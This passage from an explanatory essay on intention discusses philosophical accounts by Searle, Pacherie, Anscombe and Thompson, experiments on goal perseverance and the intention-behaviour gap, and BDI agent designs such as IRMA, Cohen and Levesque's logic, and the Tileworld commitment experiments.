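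This broad definition makes it easy to defend the claim that babies and tennis players represent things, but it also weakens the claim. If representing a condition only means having it as a condition of satisfaction, Armstrong and Burge can agree that people represent the causal condition, since they already accept it as a condition of satisfaction. That agreement isn't enough for Searle, because he distinguishes conditions that come from an intention's content from conditions that come from elsewhere. The mirror example shows that seeing has a causal condition, but not whether that condition comes from content or from elsewhere.

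Searle's account of experience is not entirely settled either. On his 1983 theory, as Pacherie describes it, a person who is conscious of acting experiences her intention as causing her movement. In 2005, however, he says that the causal condition is typically not available to experience. In *Closing the Gap*, Kelly (2005) finds a conflict within Searle's own work over the causal condition on perception, as well as one between Searle and the phenomenologists.

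Harman and Velleman have a different reason for including the cause in the intention's content. Both treat intending as a kind of belief for which the decision itself is the evidence, so Mara would naturally believe that she will go because of this decision. Harman says that to intend to do something is to intend that one will do it because of that very intention. Velleman describes intentions as self-fulfilling expectations that represent themselves as self-fulfilling. This defence explains the self-reference better than Searle does, but it works only for people who expect to do what they intend. The forgetful man with the bills does not expect to post them, so he cannot believe that his intention will cause him to post them.

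### Two intentions to drink

Pacherie's best example in support of Searle is a thirsty woman who is about to drink from a glass at ten o'clock. A loud noise startles her, and she forgets about drinking. At five past ten she forms a new intention to drink, and does so. She has acted only on the second intention, although both were intentions to drink from the same glass in the same way. To explain this, we seem to need the words "this very intention". Her desire for water needs no such words, since the drink at five past ten satisfies it just as well.

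The same could happen over several days. Suppose Mara forgets Tuesday's decision, sees a poster on Friday and decides afresh to go to the concert. On Searle's theory, she carries out Friday's decision but not Tuesday's. On Gilbert's, she seems to have made no mistake about Tuesday's decision, because it still stood when she went and it committed her only to going. Searle describes how a decision produces an action, whereas Gilbert describes what a person must do to avoid a mistake, and Mara can avoid the mistake even if Tuesday's decision produces nothing.

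A critic can accept Searle's verdict about the glass without accepting his claim about content. If a person carries out an intention only when that intention causes her to act, then she did not carry out the first intention to drink, because it did not cause the drinking. The causal condition is then part of the rule for carrying out intentions, and the content of each intention can still be simply to drink. The example therefore supports the causal condition more strongly than it supports the claim that an intention's content refers to the intention itself.

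### Plans and movements

Pacherie tries to explain how an intention in action could have self-referring content without any thought about causes. She draws on Marc Jeannerod's research into how the brain prepares movements. According to Jeannerod, the brain forms motor representations of both the body as a source of force and the goal of the movement. They represent objects in a "pragmatic" way, in terms of what the person can do with them. A motor representation of a small box, for example, would specify how to grasp it with a thumb and forefinger, without classifying it as a box.

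Some of the evidence comes from patients with brain damage. One patient could not recognise objects, but when asked to pick them up she reached accurately and opened her hand to suit their size and shape. Patients with damage to a different pathway can recognise objects but have trouble reaching for and grasping them. Pacherie warns that the two systems are not fully separate, since someone who picks a red apple out of a pile of green ones needs both.

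She identifies Searle's intentions in action with these motor representations because both start a movement and then guide it to completion. Their content takes the form of a process. For example, a person drinking from a glass starts with an estimate of its weight and corrects their grip as they lift it. The feedback they need is available only because they have already begun to act.

This gives Pacherie an answer to the cases of the magnet and the glass. In the first, the man's intention in action represents a particular process in his body that ends with his arm in the air, but the magnet lifts his arm by another process. In the second, the intention at ten o'clock depends on seeing the glass then, and on that perception leading to the reaching and grasping. At five past ten, a new perception leads to them instead. The perceptions an intention contains tie it to a particular occasion,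 so it doesn't need to include a further thought about itself. Pacherie concludes that Searle is right if he means that the self-reference comes from the content, but wrong if he means that it is a basic part of the content that nothing else explains.

A baby can therefore have an intention in action without any concept of causing. A prior intention requires more. To decide to raise her arm later, Mara needs the concept of raising an arm, which covers many different movements, and some awareness of her own intentions in action and what they do. Pacherie thinks this awareness may come from imagining movements. Imagining a movement activates some of the same brain areas as making it, and preparing or imagining a movement raises the heart rate. Jeannerod suggests that people become conscious of a motor representation when something delays or blocks the movement. The delay separates the intention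 from its result, which could help a person form an idea of herself as the one who produces the result.

It would be strange if people felt responsible only for blocked actions. Pacherie replies that people can also become aware of a motor representation by attending to it, and that they have a faint sense that even their automatic actions are their own.

In later work, Pacherie distinguishes three levels of intention. A distal intention is a plan for later, such as Mara's on Tuesday. A proximal intention fits the plan to the situation when the time comes, as Mara does in setting off for the tram stop, and motor intentions control each step. One account may not suit every level, because Pacherie's explanation of self-reference depends on perceiving the objects one is acting on, and on Tuesday Mara has not yet seen the tram or the hall. So the explanation works for intentions in action but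 not for decisions made in advance, which are the intentions people most often confuse with desires.

### Action without a separate cause

Searle's theory assumes that an intention is distinct from the movement it causes. Anscombe rejected this assumption. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) presents part of her argument under the heading that intentional actions are not accompanied by "extra features". On her view, we don't discover what makes an action intentional by looking for another event just before it.

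Anscombe says that a person's practical knowledge of what she is doing is "the cause of what it understands". The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains that Anscombe means a formal cause, not an efficient one. An efficient cause makes something happen, as a push makes a door open. A formal cause makes something the kind of thing it is. Mara's understanding of what she is doing on Friday evening makes a walk, a wait and a tram ride into one action of going to a concert, and it need not also be an efficient cause of them.

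Michael Thompson, who thinks that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it, draws on how people explain what they do. If someone asks Mara why she is putting on her coat, she can say "I'm going to a concert" or "I intend to go to a concert". The two answers seem to give the same explanation. Thompson can explain why, because on his view both describe an action in progress. Someone who thinks of intentions as states of mind has to say why the two kinds of explanation, one by an action and the other by a state of mind, so reliably go together.

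Thompson can also explain why people intend to do things, whereas they can want almost anything to be the case. "I intend to go home" is hard to restate as an intention that something be true. "I intend that I will have got home" could be fulfilled by someone carrying me there. This suggests a simpler account of the man whose arm someone else hoists with a rope. If he intended to raise his arm, he has not done what he intended, because someone else raised it, and we may not need a clause about causes to see this. Searle could answer that the clause is still needed for the two intentions to drink, because in that case the person did exactly what she had first intended to do.

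McDowell, who thinks there is one intention all along, also leaves out one of Searle's causes. He adds that a person can be crossing a street and never get across, because a bus may hit her halfway. She is crossing intentionally the whole time, but until she reaches the other side, there is no completed crossing for her intention to be about.

Thompson's view already has trouble with people who plan to blink tomorrow or who take a wrong turning on the way home. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds more complicated intentions, such as intending not to be hit by a car, to have either wine or dessert but not both, or to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio. It is hard to say which action someone with one of these intentions is already on the way to performing. Beliefs raise a related problem. Mara goes to the hall on Friday because she believes the concert is on Friday. If her belief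 is a state of mind but her intention is not, Thompson needs to explain how the two work together.

Anscombe and Thompson do not think that an action is a movement with an intention as its efficient cause, so they do not have to say how an intention causes a movement in the right way. But they still have to distinguish the man who shakes as a signal from the one who shakes because he is nervous. They can say that only the first man's shaking is part of his signalling. This is true, but it does not explain what makes the shaking part of his signalling, as the causal theorist was trying to do.

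Another argument against treating intentions as causes is that a cause is supposed to come before its effect, but someone who waves on the spur of the moment may have no intention to wave until she starts waving. A causal theorist can answer this argument more easily, by replying that some causes operate at the same time as their effects and sustain them, as a hand does when it holds a door open.

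### The gap

Searle thinks that intentions cause actions but don't make them inevitable. In *Rationality in Action* (2001), he says that people normally don't experience one stage of deciding and acting as sufficient to produce the next. He calls this "the gap".

Mara would face a gap at three points. On Monday, her reasons for going did not force her to decide to go. On Friday evening, she has decided and knows it is time to leave, but she still has to set off. Once she is on the tram, she still has to carry on, since she could get off at any stop. The gap between deciding and acting makes weakness of will possible, but it does not explain why a smoker who has decided to quit gives in tonight after resisting last night.

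Searle's claim is consistent with the causal condition. Tuesday's decision has to help cause Mara to go if she is to carry it out, but it doesn't have to guarantee that she will. A reviewer of Searle's *Rationality in Action* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that a successful action leaves no gap. Suppose someone intends to air a room and opens the window. Her reasons led to an intention, which led to an action that she completed. The reviewer concludes that on this occasion her state of mind was in a sense a sufficient cause of the action, as long as she was in control throughout.

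Searle can reply that a person whose intention led her to open the window might still have left it shut. The reviewer calls a cause sufficient if it brought about the event in this particular case, whereas Searle means that nothing else could have happened, so they disagree less than they seem to. The reviewer makes a better point about how people think of their own reasons. Searle requires an agent not to regard her reasons as sufficient causes, but someone who takes an umbrella because it is about to rain may regard the rain as a sufficient cause. Small children also act for reasons, although they could hardly have a view about whether their reasons were sufficient.

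Kaufmann's *Self-in-a-Vat* (2005) quotes Searle as saying that, if a person's reasons and intentions do not settle what she does, "nothing fills the gap, you just make up your mind". But Searle also holds that acting for a reason requires a self that chooses which reasons to act on. Kaufmann objects that this in effect makes the self the missing cause, although Searle describes it as only a formal requirement of rational action.

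Feeling free to get off the tram does not show that Mara could, since something in her brain might already have settled that she will stay on. Searle recognises this, and suggests that the gap might be real if chance events at the quantum level leave open what the brain will do next. Kaufmann replies that billiard balls are also made of particles that obey quantum mechanics, yet they roll quite predictably. Even if the brain is less predictable than a billiard ball, habits or the surroundings might settle what happens, and chance alone would not give Mara any more control over whether she reaches the concert.

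## Do people behave differently once they have formed an intention?

Nobody watching Mara on Tuesday evening could have told that she had decided to go to the concert. But if deciding gave her a new state of mind, it should eventually make her do things that merely wanting to go would not. This is hard to test because people usually intend to do what they most want to do, so theories of intention and of desire predict the same behaviour. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, avoided this problem with a computer game in which players had two equally attractive goals.

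### How a reward-maximiser moves

Players used the arrow keys to move a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants. The researchers asked them to take as few steps as possible and never mentioned intentions. They also ran the game with a Markov decision process, a standard method for finding the best series of actions when each one affects what is possible next. This program represented an agent with desires but no intentions.

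The program gains 30 points for reaching either restaurant and loses a thirtieth of a point for each step. Each step of delay multiplies the value of later points by 0.9. If we ignore the tiny penalty for steps and the chance of being pushed off course, a restaurant n steps away is worth 30 × 0.9^(n − 1) points, which is 19.7 points at five steps and 15.9 at seven. The program nearly always makes the move with the highest value, with a little randomness to allow for human slips. If two moves have the same value, it is equally likely to make either.

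These values depend only on where the figure is now. Unlike a person who has decided on one of the restaurants, the program keeps no record of which one the figure was approaching a moment ago, so the figure's earlier direction cannot influence its next move.

### Pushed off course

In the first experiment, 50 students at Zhejiang University played ten rounds each. They knew that every step carried a 10 per cent risk of a random push into a neighbouring square. In the last round, the researchers timed the push for when a player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, and it sent the figure one square away from the chosen restaurant. A player who had been six steps from both restaurants was now seven steps from the one she had chosen and five from the other.

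The program went to the nearer restaurant in all 50 of its runs, but 35 of the 50 students (70 per cent) carried on to the one they had first chosen. Cheng and colleagues call this "goal perseverance". The students lost little by carrying on, since it took two extra key presses and they all received the same bonus.

A few of the random pushes in earlier rounds left a player equally far from both restaurants. People then kept to their first choice in 30 of 41 cases, and the program did so in 26 of 52. These cases are few, but they are useful because misjudged distances can't explain the players' choices.

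### Closing off options

For the second experiment, the researchers added barriers that created crossroads. One path led to a single restaurant, while the other kept both within reach. The paths were equally short, so the program favoured neither. Twenty students played 289 rounds each. They showed no clear preference when they started at the crossroads, but when they had walked four steps before reaching it, they took the path to a single restaurant 86 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues call this "self-binding", after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

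The effect was smaller in a repeat of the experiment with 31 online players, who took the single-restaurant path 64 per cent of the time after four steps. Players who started at the crossroads took it only 34 per cent of the time, as if they wanted to keep their options open until they had made up their minds. Another 30 players saw the same barriers, but with the restaurants moved slightly so that either path led to both restaurants. They showed no preference between the paths, so the layout of the barriers does not explain the result.

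One older piece of evidence that people benefit from binding themselves is Ariely and Wertenbroch's well-known 2002 paper, which reported that deadlines help people stop procrastinating. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) repeated one of that paper's studies with adults and did not get the same results.

The last experiment tested whether people plan beyond their current goal. Twenty students played a game like Pac-Man, with two dots on the screen. Whenever a player ate one, a new dot appeared and the other stayed where it was. A player who had already planned to eat the remaining dot next should favour it over the new one. When the two were equally far away, players chose the old dot slightly more often and set off towards it about 50 milliseconds sooner. When one dot was five steps further away than the other, players chose it 17 per cent of the time if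 it was old and 4 per cent if it was new. Cheng and colleagues call this a "temporal leap". It is the weakest of their three findings, because the old dot had been on the screen for longer and players may have been quicker to find it.

### A richer model of desire

These results count against one simple model of desire, and a reductionist could propose a better one. Perhaps choosing a restaurant makes a person want it more, which is also how Audi might explain the man who picks one of two bookshops. The increase would not have to be large. A restaurant seven steps away would have to be worth just over 37 points, instead of 30, for the program to keep heading there when the other is five steps away. A penalty of four points for changing direction would have the same effect.

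Such a penalty is plausible because making a new plan takes effort. *Building momentum*, a 2025 study, explains why people persist too long with a goal by treating the goal's value as having a kind of momentum. In simulations, valuing goals this way did little harm when their prospects changed gradually.

Both changes require the program to keep a record of where it is heading and to favour that restaurant because of the record. This is part of what Bratman means by an intention, so a reductionist who accepts the changes has moved closer to his view. But on Bratman's theory an intention settles the question of what to do, and the Pac-Man game gives only limited support for that. Players abandoned the old dot more often the further away it was, as we would expect if their earlier plan had only made it somewhat more attractive. Bratman could reply that people reconsider when they see a much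 better option.

Players' choices at the crossroads are harder to explain this way. Neither a stronger desire for one restaurant nor a penalty for changing direction gives a player a reason to avoid a path that leads to both, because that path is just as short as the other. Cheng and colleagues consider whether players were avoiding the effort of thinking about two restaurants. But working out which path closes off an option also takes effort, and saving effort would not explain why players who started at the crossroads preferred the open path. They also mention a 2022 study by Chu and Schulz, in which adults and young children chose which of two kittens to help. Participants tended to stick to their choice even when that kitten became the harder one to help, although the task needed hardly any thought.

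Cheng and colleagues suggest that people act in ways that would make their intentions clear to an onlooker, even when they are alone. A reductionist could accept this and treat the wish to be understood as one more desire. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* also gives reductionists some support. Participants had to fill a net with one kind of seafood to earn a reward, and they stuck to their choice more than an optimal model did. The study links this persistence to selective attention and to the vmPFC, a region at the front of the brain. Sinhababu would expect a link with attention because he thinks desires direct it.

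### Someone reading a book

In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the push and then varied who else was present. Each version had 50 new participants.

| Situation | Carried on to the first restaurant |
|---|---|
| Alone, original experiment | 70% |
| Alone, repeated | 56% |
| Someone reading a book in the room | 86% |
| Playing beside a program they took for a person | 88% |
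| Playing beside another person | 92% |

The difference between the two experiments with people playing alone could easily be due to chance. The effect of company is clearer, and it is surprising because the person with the book was not watching the game. The players who shared a screen also tended to avoid each other's restaurants, although the researchers had told them it did not matter if they chose the same one.

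Bratman argues that people plan both to save themselves thought and because they need to be able to count on one another. The second reason fits this result better, because the presence of a stranger with a book should make no difference if people kept their intentions only to save themselves thought. But the players may just have wanted to avoid looking indecisive, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they did.

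In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues studied 50 Chinese children aged five and six. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the six-year-olds stuck to a future goal when a better one appeared, but the five-year-olds did not. Children with better control of their attention were more likely to stick to their goal, which suggests that keeping a commitment takes some effort even when nobody has asked for one.

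### "He hasn't bought tickets yet"

Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, studied how ordinary speakers distinguish other people's intentions from their desires, but not what the two states really are. They propose that a speaker calls a state an intention if it is about the person's own action, results from reasoning and involves commitment.

The researchers first looked at verbs in American newspapers and magazines. What people "intend", "plan" or "decide" concerned themselves in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for what they "want", "wish" or "hope". They then asked students to fill in missing verbs from a list. In "I am serious: I _____ you to be back by midnight!", 94 per cent chose a verb of desire. When the researchers removed "you", so that the speaker was talking about coming back herself, 82 per cent chose a verb of intention.

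To test the role of reasoning, they asked students to choose the missing verb in a story about Carl, who gives money to charity. In one version, Carl wanted to impress his relatives, "so he _____ to make a large charity donation", and 97 per cent of the students chose a verb of intention. Only 43 per cent did so in the version where Carl was still at an early stage and didn't know much about charities.

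One item on commitment described a woman who might move to Europe. When she had already given notice, 84 per cent of the students chose a verb of intention, compared with 41 per cent when she was going "next year" and 15 per cent when she was going "some day" and it had been her childhood dream. In another item, the speaker doubts that a man who likes the band U2 "_____ to go to the concert", because he has no tickets yet. 83 per cent chose a verb of intention, so they treated the missing tickets as evidence about what he intended, not what he wanted.

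The participants were American college students filling in a long questionnaire in English, and they could choose only from the verbs on the list. The results still show that people other than philosophers draw the distinction. They don't show whether it matches a real difference in people's minds, because speakers could agree on how to use two words that both refer to the same kind of state.

### Intending to exercise

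Health psychologists have collected far more data on intention. They usually ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I intend to engage in physical activity at least five times per week", and later check what they did. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour across 465 studies, so intention accounts for about 18 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Part of the correlation reflects habit, since people who already exercise usually intend to continue. In the 239 studies that took past behaviour into account, the correlation fell to 0.22.

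To find out whether intentions cause behaviour, researchers have to change some people's intentions and compare their behaviour with that of a control group. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that did this. The average change was 0.66 standard deviations in intention but only 0.36 in behaviour. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated groups had a stronger intention to act than about 75 per cent of the control group, but acted more than about 64 per cent of the control group did. Experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more.

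Later reviews cover narrower areas. Conner and Norman describe one from 2012 on physical activity, in which 11 experiments changed intentions by 0.45 but behaviour by only 0.15. Another, from 2016, covered 25 experiments on exercise and diet and found changes of 0.64 in intentions and 0.41 in behaviour. Changes in intentions may not fully explain these changes in behaviour, because Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments that hardly affected intentions but still changed behaviour by 0.20, perhaps by making people more confident that they could succeed.

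Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, compare this shortfall to the proverbial road to hell, paved with good intentions. The shortfall doesn't necessarily show that commitment is weak, because the questionnaires don't cleanly separate intending from wanting. On Monday, Mara might have agreed fairly strongly that she intended to go to the concert when she only had a strong desire to go. An experiment that makes people agree a little more strongly may have made them keener without getting any of them to decide.

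Another way to study the gap is to sort people by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Prestwich (2015) credits this approach to a 1998 study by Orbell and Sheeran. People who intended to act but didn't may have forgotten, like the man who still has the bills in his pocket. They may have changed their minds, like Susie, who intended to leave her boyfriend until he pleaded with her. Or they may have been unable to act, like someone who meant to go for a run but broke an ankle. On Gilbert's account, only the forgetful man has failed to do what he was still committed to doing.

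In a 2007 study by Conner and Godin, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable, but only at 0.27 among those whose intentions were unstable. So part of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from people who no longer had the intention when the time came to act. Intentions also predict behaviour less well among poorer people, possibly because the same goal is harder to reach with less time and money. If so, that part of the gap reflects their circumstances rather than weaker commitment.

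### If-then plans

People can narrow the gap by deciding when and where they will act. Peter Gollwitzer calls such decisions "implementation intentions". Mara would form one if she told herself on Tuesday, "If it's Thursday lunchtime, I'll buy the ticket." In a 1997 study by Gollwitzer and Brandstätter, which Cheng and colleagues describe, students listed projects they wanted to finish over Christmas. Those who followed instructions to plan in more detail were more likely to finish them. Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans in 2006 and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on whether people reached their goals.

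This is larger than the effect of strengthening an intention, but the two figures measure different things. Studies of if-then plans typically start with people who already have a goal and measure what a more specific plan adds. They support Bratman's claim that people have to fill in their partial plans, and they suggest that filling them in early helps. They don't compare people who have decided with people who only want something, so they can't show what Mara gained when she first made up her mind.

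### The students who turned back

In the first experiment with the push, 15 of the 50 students went to the nearer restaurant. They did what the researchers had asked, so it would be strange to call them irrational for dropping their first choice. The other 35 took a longer route than necessary, but they may have been following a habit of persistence that helps them in other situations. The experiment shows that people tend to stick with their first choice, but we can't infer from the number who did so which group acted more rationally.

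Malle and Knobe expect people to find fault with someone who intends to go to a talk and to go running at the same time, but not with someone who only wants to do both. If they are right, most people accept plan consistency as a norm. This would matter to Bratman, who asks whether people who already plan would still accept the norms on reflection. Raz could agree that most people accept the norm and say that they are mistaken to do so.

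Experiments can test some of the claims that philosophers use to defend the norms. For example, Bratman first argued that people who plan coherently get more of what they want, and researchers could test this by following people for several years. Even if it is true, it would not explain why Mara should buy a ticket on this particular Thursday.

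## Can a program be built with commitments, and not only goals or rewards?

The program that Cheng and colleagues compared with people kept no record of which restaurant it had been heading for. Programmers can add such a record, and some began doing so in the 1980s. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working program with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions was PRS, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987. Computer scientists call such a program a BDI agent. Its "beliefs" are database entries, such as "the screen on terminal 4 is blank", and the word does not imply that the program is conscious.

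### A robot and a blank screen

In 1988 Bratman worked with two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, to turn his theory into a software design that later writers call IRMA. They thought earlier research had dealt with only half of the problem at a time. Planning programs could work out the steps to a goal, but their designers assumed that the world wouldn't change in the meantime. Decision theorists explained how to choose between options, but assumed that someone had already worked out what the options were.

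Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Suppose Rosie has adopted a plan to fix a faulty display, and has not yet filled in the details. Four processes then work on the plan:

1. The means-end reasoner proposes ways of filling the gaps, such as replacing the picture tube. It draws on a library of recipes that Rosie knows but has not adopted. It can run early, but it has to run before the plan fails for lack of a step.
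2. The opportunity analyser proposes options that have nothing to do with existing plans, when something in the surroundings changes.
3. The filter compares each option with the plans Rosie has already adopted, and normally discards any that conflict with them. An override runs alongside it and looks for signs that a conflicting option is important enough to consider anyway.
4. Deliberation weighs the options that remain and adds the winner to Rosie's plans.

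The filter saves work only if running it takes much less computation than deliberating, so it may have to be crude. For example, it could check only whether two jobs overlap in time and place. A crude filter may be "leaky", letting through options that conflict with the plan, or "clogged", blocking options that are compatible with it.

The override can also prompt Rosie to reconsider when doing so isn't worth the time. It helps when Rosie sets off with a new tube, because tubes often burn out, and finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down. Rosie reconsiders and saves a tube by turning the contrast up. On another job, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie makes a complicated comparison and finds that repair is slightly better, but the comparison took more time than the improvement was worth. Bratman and colleagues call an agent "cautious" when it reconsiders in a case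 like this and "bold" when it carries on. If tubes are expensive, reconsidering whenever there is a chance of saving one may be a good policy, although it will sometimes waste time.

No override could avoid all such mistakes. If it prompted Rosie to think again only when this would lead to a worthwhile change of plan, it would already have to identify the better option, and Rosie could adopt that option without deliberating.

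The design includes nearly everything in Bratman's description of intention. Rosie's plans control what it does, resist reconsideration, lead it to work out means and rule out conflicting options. The design fits his account of rationality less well. Mara can intend to go to both the dinner and the concert even though she sees that they clash, and she is then open to criticism. In Rosie, plan consistency is a check that the program runs, which is closer to Lee's view that coherence describes how intentions operate and is not a norm.

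### Around the loop

A BDI agent runs in a loop. It updates its beliefs, proposes options, filters them, deliberates about those that remain and stores the result as an intention. It then carries out the next step of a stored plan and checks whether the plan has succeeded or become impossible.

If Mara worked like this, Tuesday's decision would add "go to the concert on Friday" to her list of intentions. On Wednesday the filter would discard the dinner invitation because of that entry, and by Thursday the means-end reasoner would have proposed buying a ticket. A programmer could see the change by printing the list on Monday and again on Tuesday.

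How the program uses the list of intentions matters more than what the list is called. If a programmer only renamed it "desires", the program would behave the same way. So the design does not refute reductionists like Sinhababu, who might describe the stored entry as a desire and a belief arranged in a special way. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, thinks that designers can ignore this dispute. They have reason to treat intentions separately as long as intentions and mere desires do different jobs in the program.

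### Intention in symbols

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to say exactly when an agent may drop a goal. Their theory starts from what an agent believes and what it has chosen, and builds intention out of these. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definitions. An agent x has a persistent goal that p if three things are true:

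- CHOOSE(x, LATER p): x has chosen that p will become true later.
- BEL(x, ¬p): x believes that p is not true yet.
- BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p)): before x drops this choice, x will believe either that p has come true or that it never will.

The third clause supplies the commitment. To intend an action a is then to have a persistent goal of a particular kind:

INTEND(x, a) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

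The question mark turns a statement into a test, and the semicolon means "and then". In words, agent x is committed to having done action a just after believing it was about to do a.

This belief clause excludes many accidents. The nephew who runs over his uncle on the way to murder him does kill him, but he did not believe just beforehand that he was about to, so he has not done what he intended. The clause does not exclude the man who tries to shake as a signal and then shakes from nerves, because he did believe that he was about to shake. Searle requires that the intention cause the movement, whereas Cohen and Levesque require only that a belief come just before it.

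They define intending an outcome, as opposed to an action, in a similar way:

INTEND(x, p) = P-GOAL(x, ∃e DONE(x, T?; e; p?))

Here x is committed to bringing p about by some course of action e, after passing a test T. To pass, x must believe that some course of action e′ will achieve p, and must not have chosen against e achieving p. Since e and e′ can differ, an agent need not know every detail of what it will do. Mara can intend to get to the hall before choosing between a tram and a taxi, which fits Bratman's point that plans have gaps.

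Munindar Singh published three criticisms of the theory in 1992, which Creel and colleagues accept. The first is that, on certain assumptions, an intended outcome must happen even if the agent does nothing to achieve it. The second is that an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal has not yet been achieved, so a lumberjack who has just swung his axe cannot intend to have swung it. The third is that an agent with two intentions must know in advance how it will combine all the steps of both.

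Creel and colleagues answer the second criticism by attaching an expected result to each action. The lumberjack intends a deeper cut with every swing, so he never intends what he has just done. They answer the third by defining a weaker kind of intention, which an agent can have without a complete plan, and compare it to Searle's prior intention. They answer the first by assuming that agents do not put off acting forever. This assumption repairs the logic, but it shows how much of the theory's success depends on assumptions about the agent that are not part of the definition of intention.

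### Blind, single-minded and open-minded

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) stays closer to Bratman by treating intention as a separate attitude, not defined in terms of belief and choice. It represents the future as a tree whose branches are the things an agent could do. Some of the branches the agent believes are open fit its goals, and some of those also fit its intentions.

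Rao and Georgeff then describe three ways of being committed. An agent with "blind" commitment keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. In simplified form, this is INTEND(p) → (INTEND(p) U BEL(p)), where U means "until". A "single-minded" agent also gives up if it stops believing that success is possible, and an "open-minded" agent also gives up if the outcome is no longer one of its goals. If Mara were single-minded, she would give up her plan to go to the concert if she heard that the hall had burned down, but not if she lost all interest in the band. If she were open-minded, she would give it up in either case. Rao and Georgeff also suggest a mixture, in which an agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its chosen means.

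A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it comes to believe that it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no intention lasts for ever, so the agent must eventually believe that it has succeeded, whatever happens. They acknowledge that the proof works equally well for an agent that never acts on its intentions, and they prove a more useful result for agents that do only what they intend and do not forget what they believed.

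Rao and Georgeff's logic handles side effects better than Cohen and Levesque's, in which an agent has as a goal whatever it believes to be inevitable, including tomorrow's sunrise. Rao and Georgeff drop this rule, so a patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this always hurts, without intending the pain. Bratman says much the same about a bomber who foresees children's deaths but does not intend them.

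Both logics describe agents that are unrealistically good at logic. In Rao and Georgeff's system, an agent intends everything that is logically true, for example that Friday will be either wet or not wet. It also intends everything that follows logically from its intentions. Rao and Georgeff recognise this as a common problem with logics of this type.

A greater limitation for Bratman's purposes is that the three kinds of commitment give so little guidance on reconsidering. When Mara hears that the support band has dropped out, she still believes that she can go and still has going as a goal, so the single-minded agent and the open-minded agent would both keep the intention. Neither rule determines whether the news is worth stopping to think about, as Rosie's override does.

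### How committed should an agent be?

Programmers can answer this question by experiment. Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world called Tileworld, in which an agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and vanish as it works. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version to compare agents that reconsidered their plans at different intervals. As Cariani describes them, the cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, and the bold agent only when it had finished what it was doing. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

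In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could earn extra points by matching tiles to holes. The experiment covered 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

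The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. For some of the rates, the table gives a t-value, which compares the difference between the two agents' average scores with the variation from run to run. A value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | t-value |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

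The advantage also grew and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack explains that in a slow world, the agent has enough time to think about the few new options that turn up. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking does more harm, so the filter helps more by reducing it. In a very fast world, each missed opportunity matters more, because the agent can complete only a small share of the tasks.

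Pollack did not find the point at which caution becomes the better strategy. The two sets of results may differ because Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered at fixed intervals, whereas Pollack's filter could let through an option that seemed important. When the world changes quickly, an agent that ignores everything until it has finished can lose more than one that makes exceptions. The time that thinking takes must matter too, since an agent that could reconsider instantly would lose nothing by doing so at every time step.

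These experiments support Bratman's claim that commitment can benefit an agent with limited time, but they don't show how an override should work outside a grid. In Pollack and Ringuette's original version, the override let the agent consider a new hole only if it was worth more than the current one by a fixed number of points. With a margin of 20, an agent on its way to a 50-point hole would ignore one worth 60 but consider one worth 80. Cariani objects that the rule fails as soon as the task changes. Suppose the agent needs only 10 more points to finish, and a 10-point hole opens beside it. The agent should consider that hole, but the rule excludes it.

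Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would solve this problem, but that is what deliberation does, so the override would no longer save any work. Cariani therefore proposes that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough by some measure the agent can check with almost no effort, such as the option's distance.

If deliberation takes little computation, a program may not need a filter. Cariani accepts this for simple tasks but doubts it for open-ended ones, such as deciding when to change the subject in a conversation. In *Proactive AI*, Yang (2026) takes a different approach to conversation, using a language model in a system that can plan messages to send hours or days later. In one example, a user mentions an interview tomorrow, and the system plans to wish her luck in the morning. If she then says the interview is off, the system can cancel the message.

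Yang cites Bratman, and Cohen and Levesque, for the idea that plans must persist but stay open to revision. Yang's system, however, must reconsider every message before sending it, which Bratman and colleagues would call very cautious. The stored plan determines when the system will next consider writing to the user, and gives it a draft, but settles much less than Mara's decision does. Reconsidering seems sensible for a message, because rereading it takes little time and a cheerful note about a cancelled interview could hurt.

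### Worshipping rules on purpose
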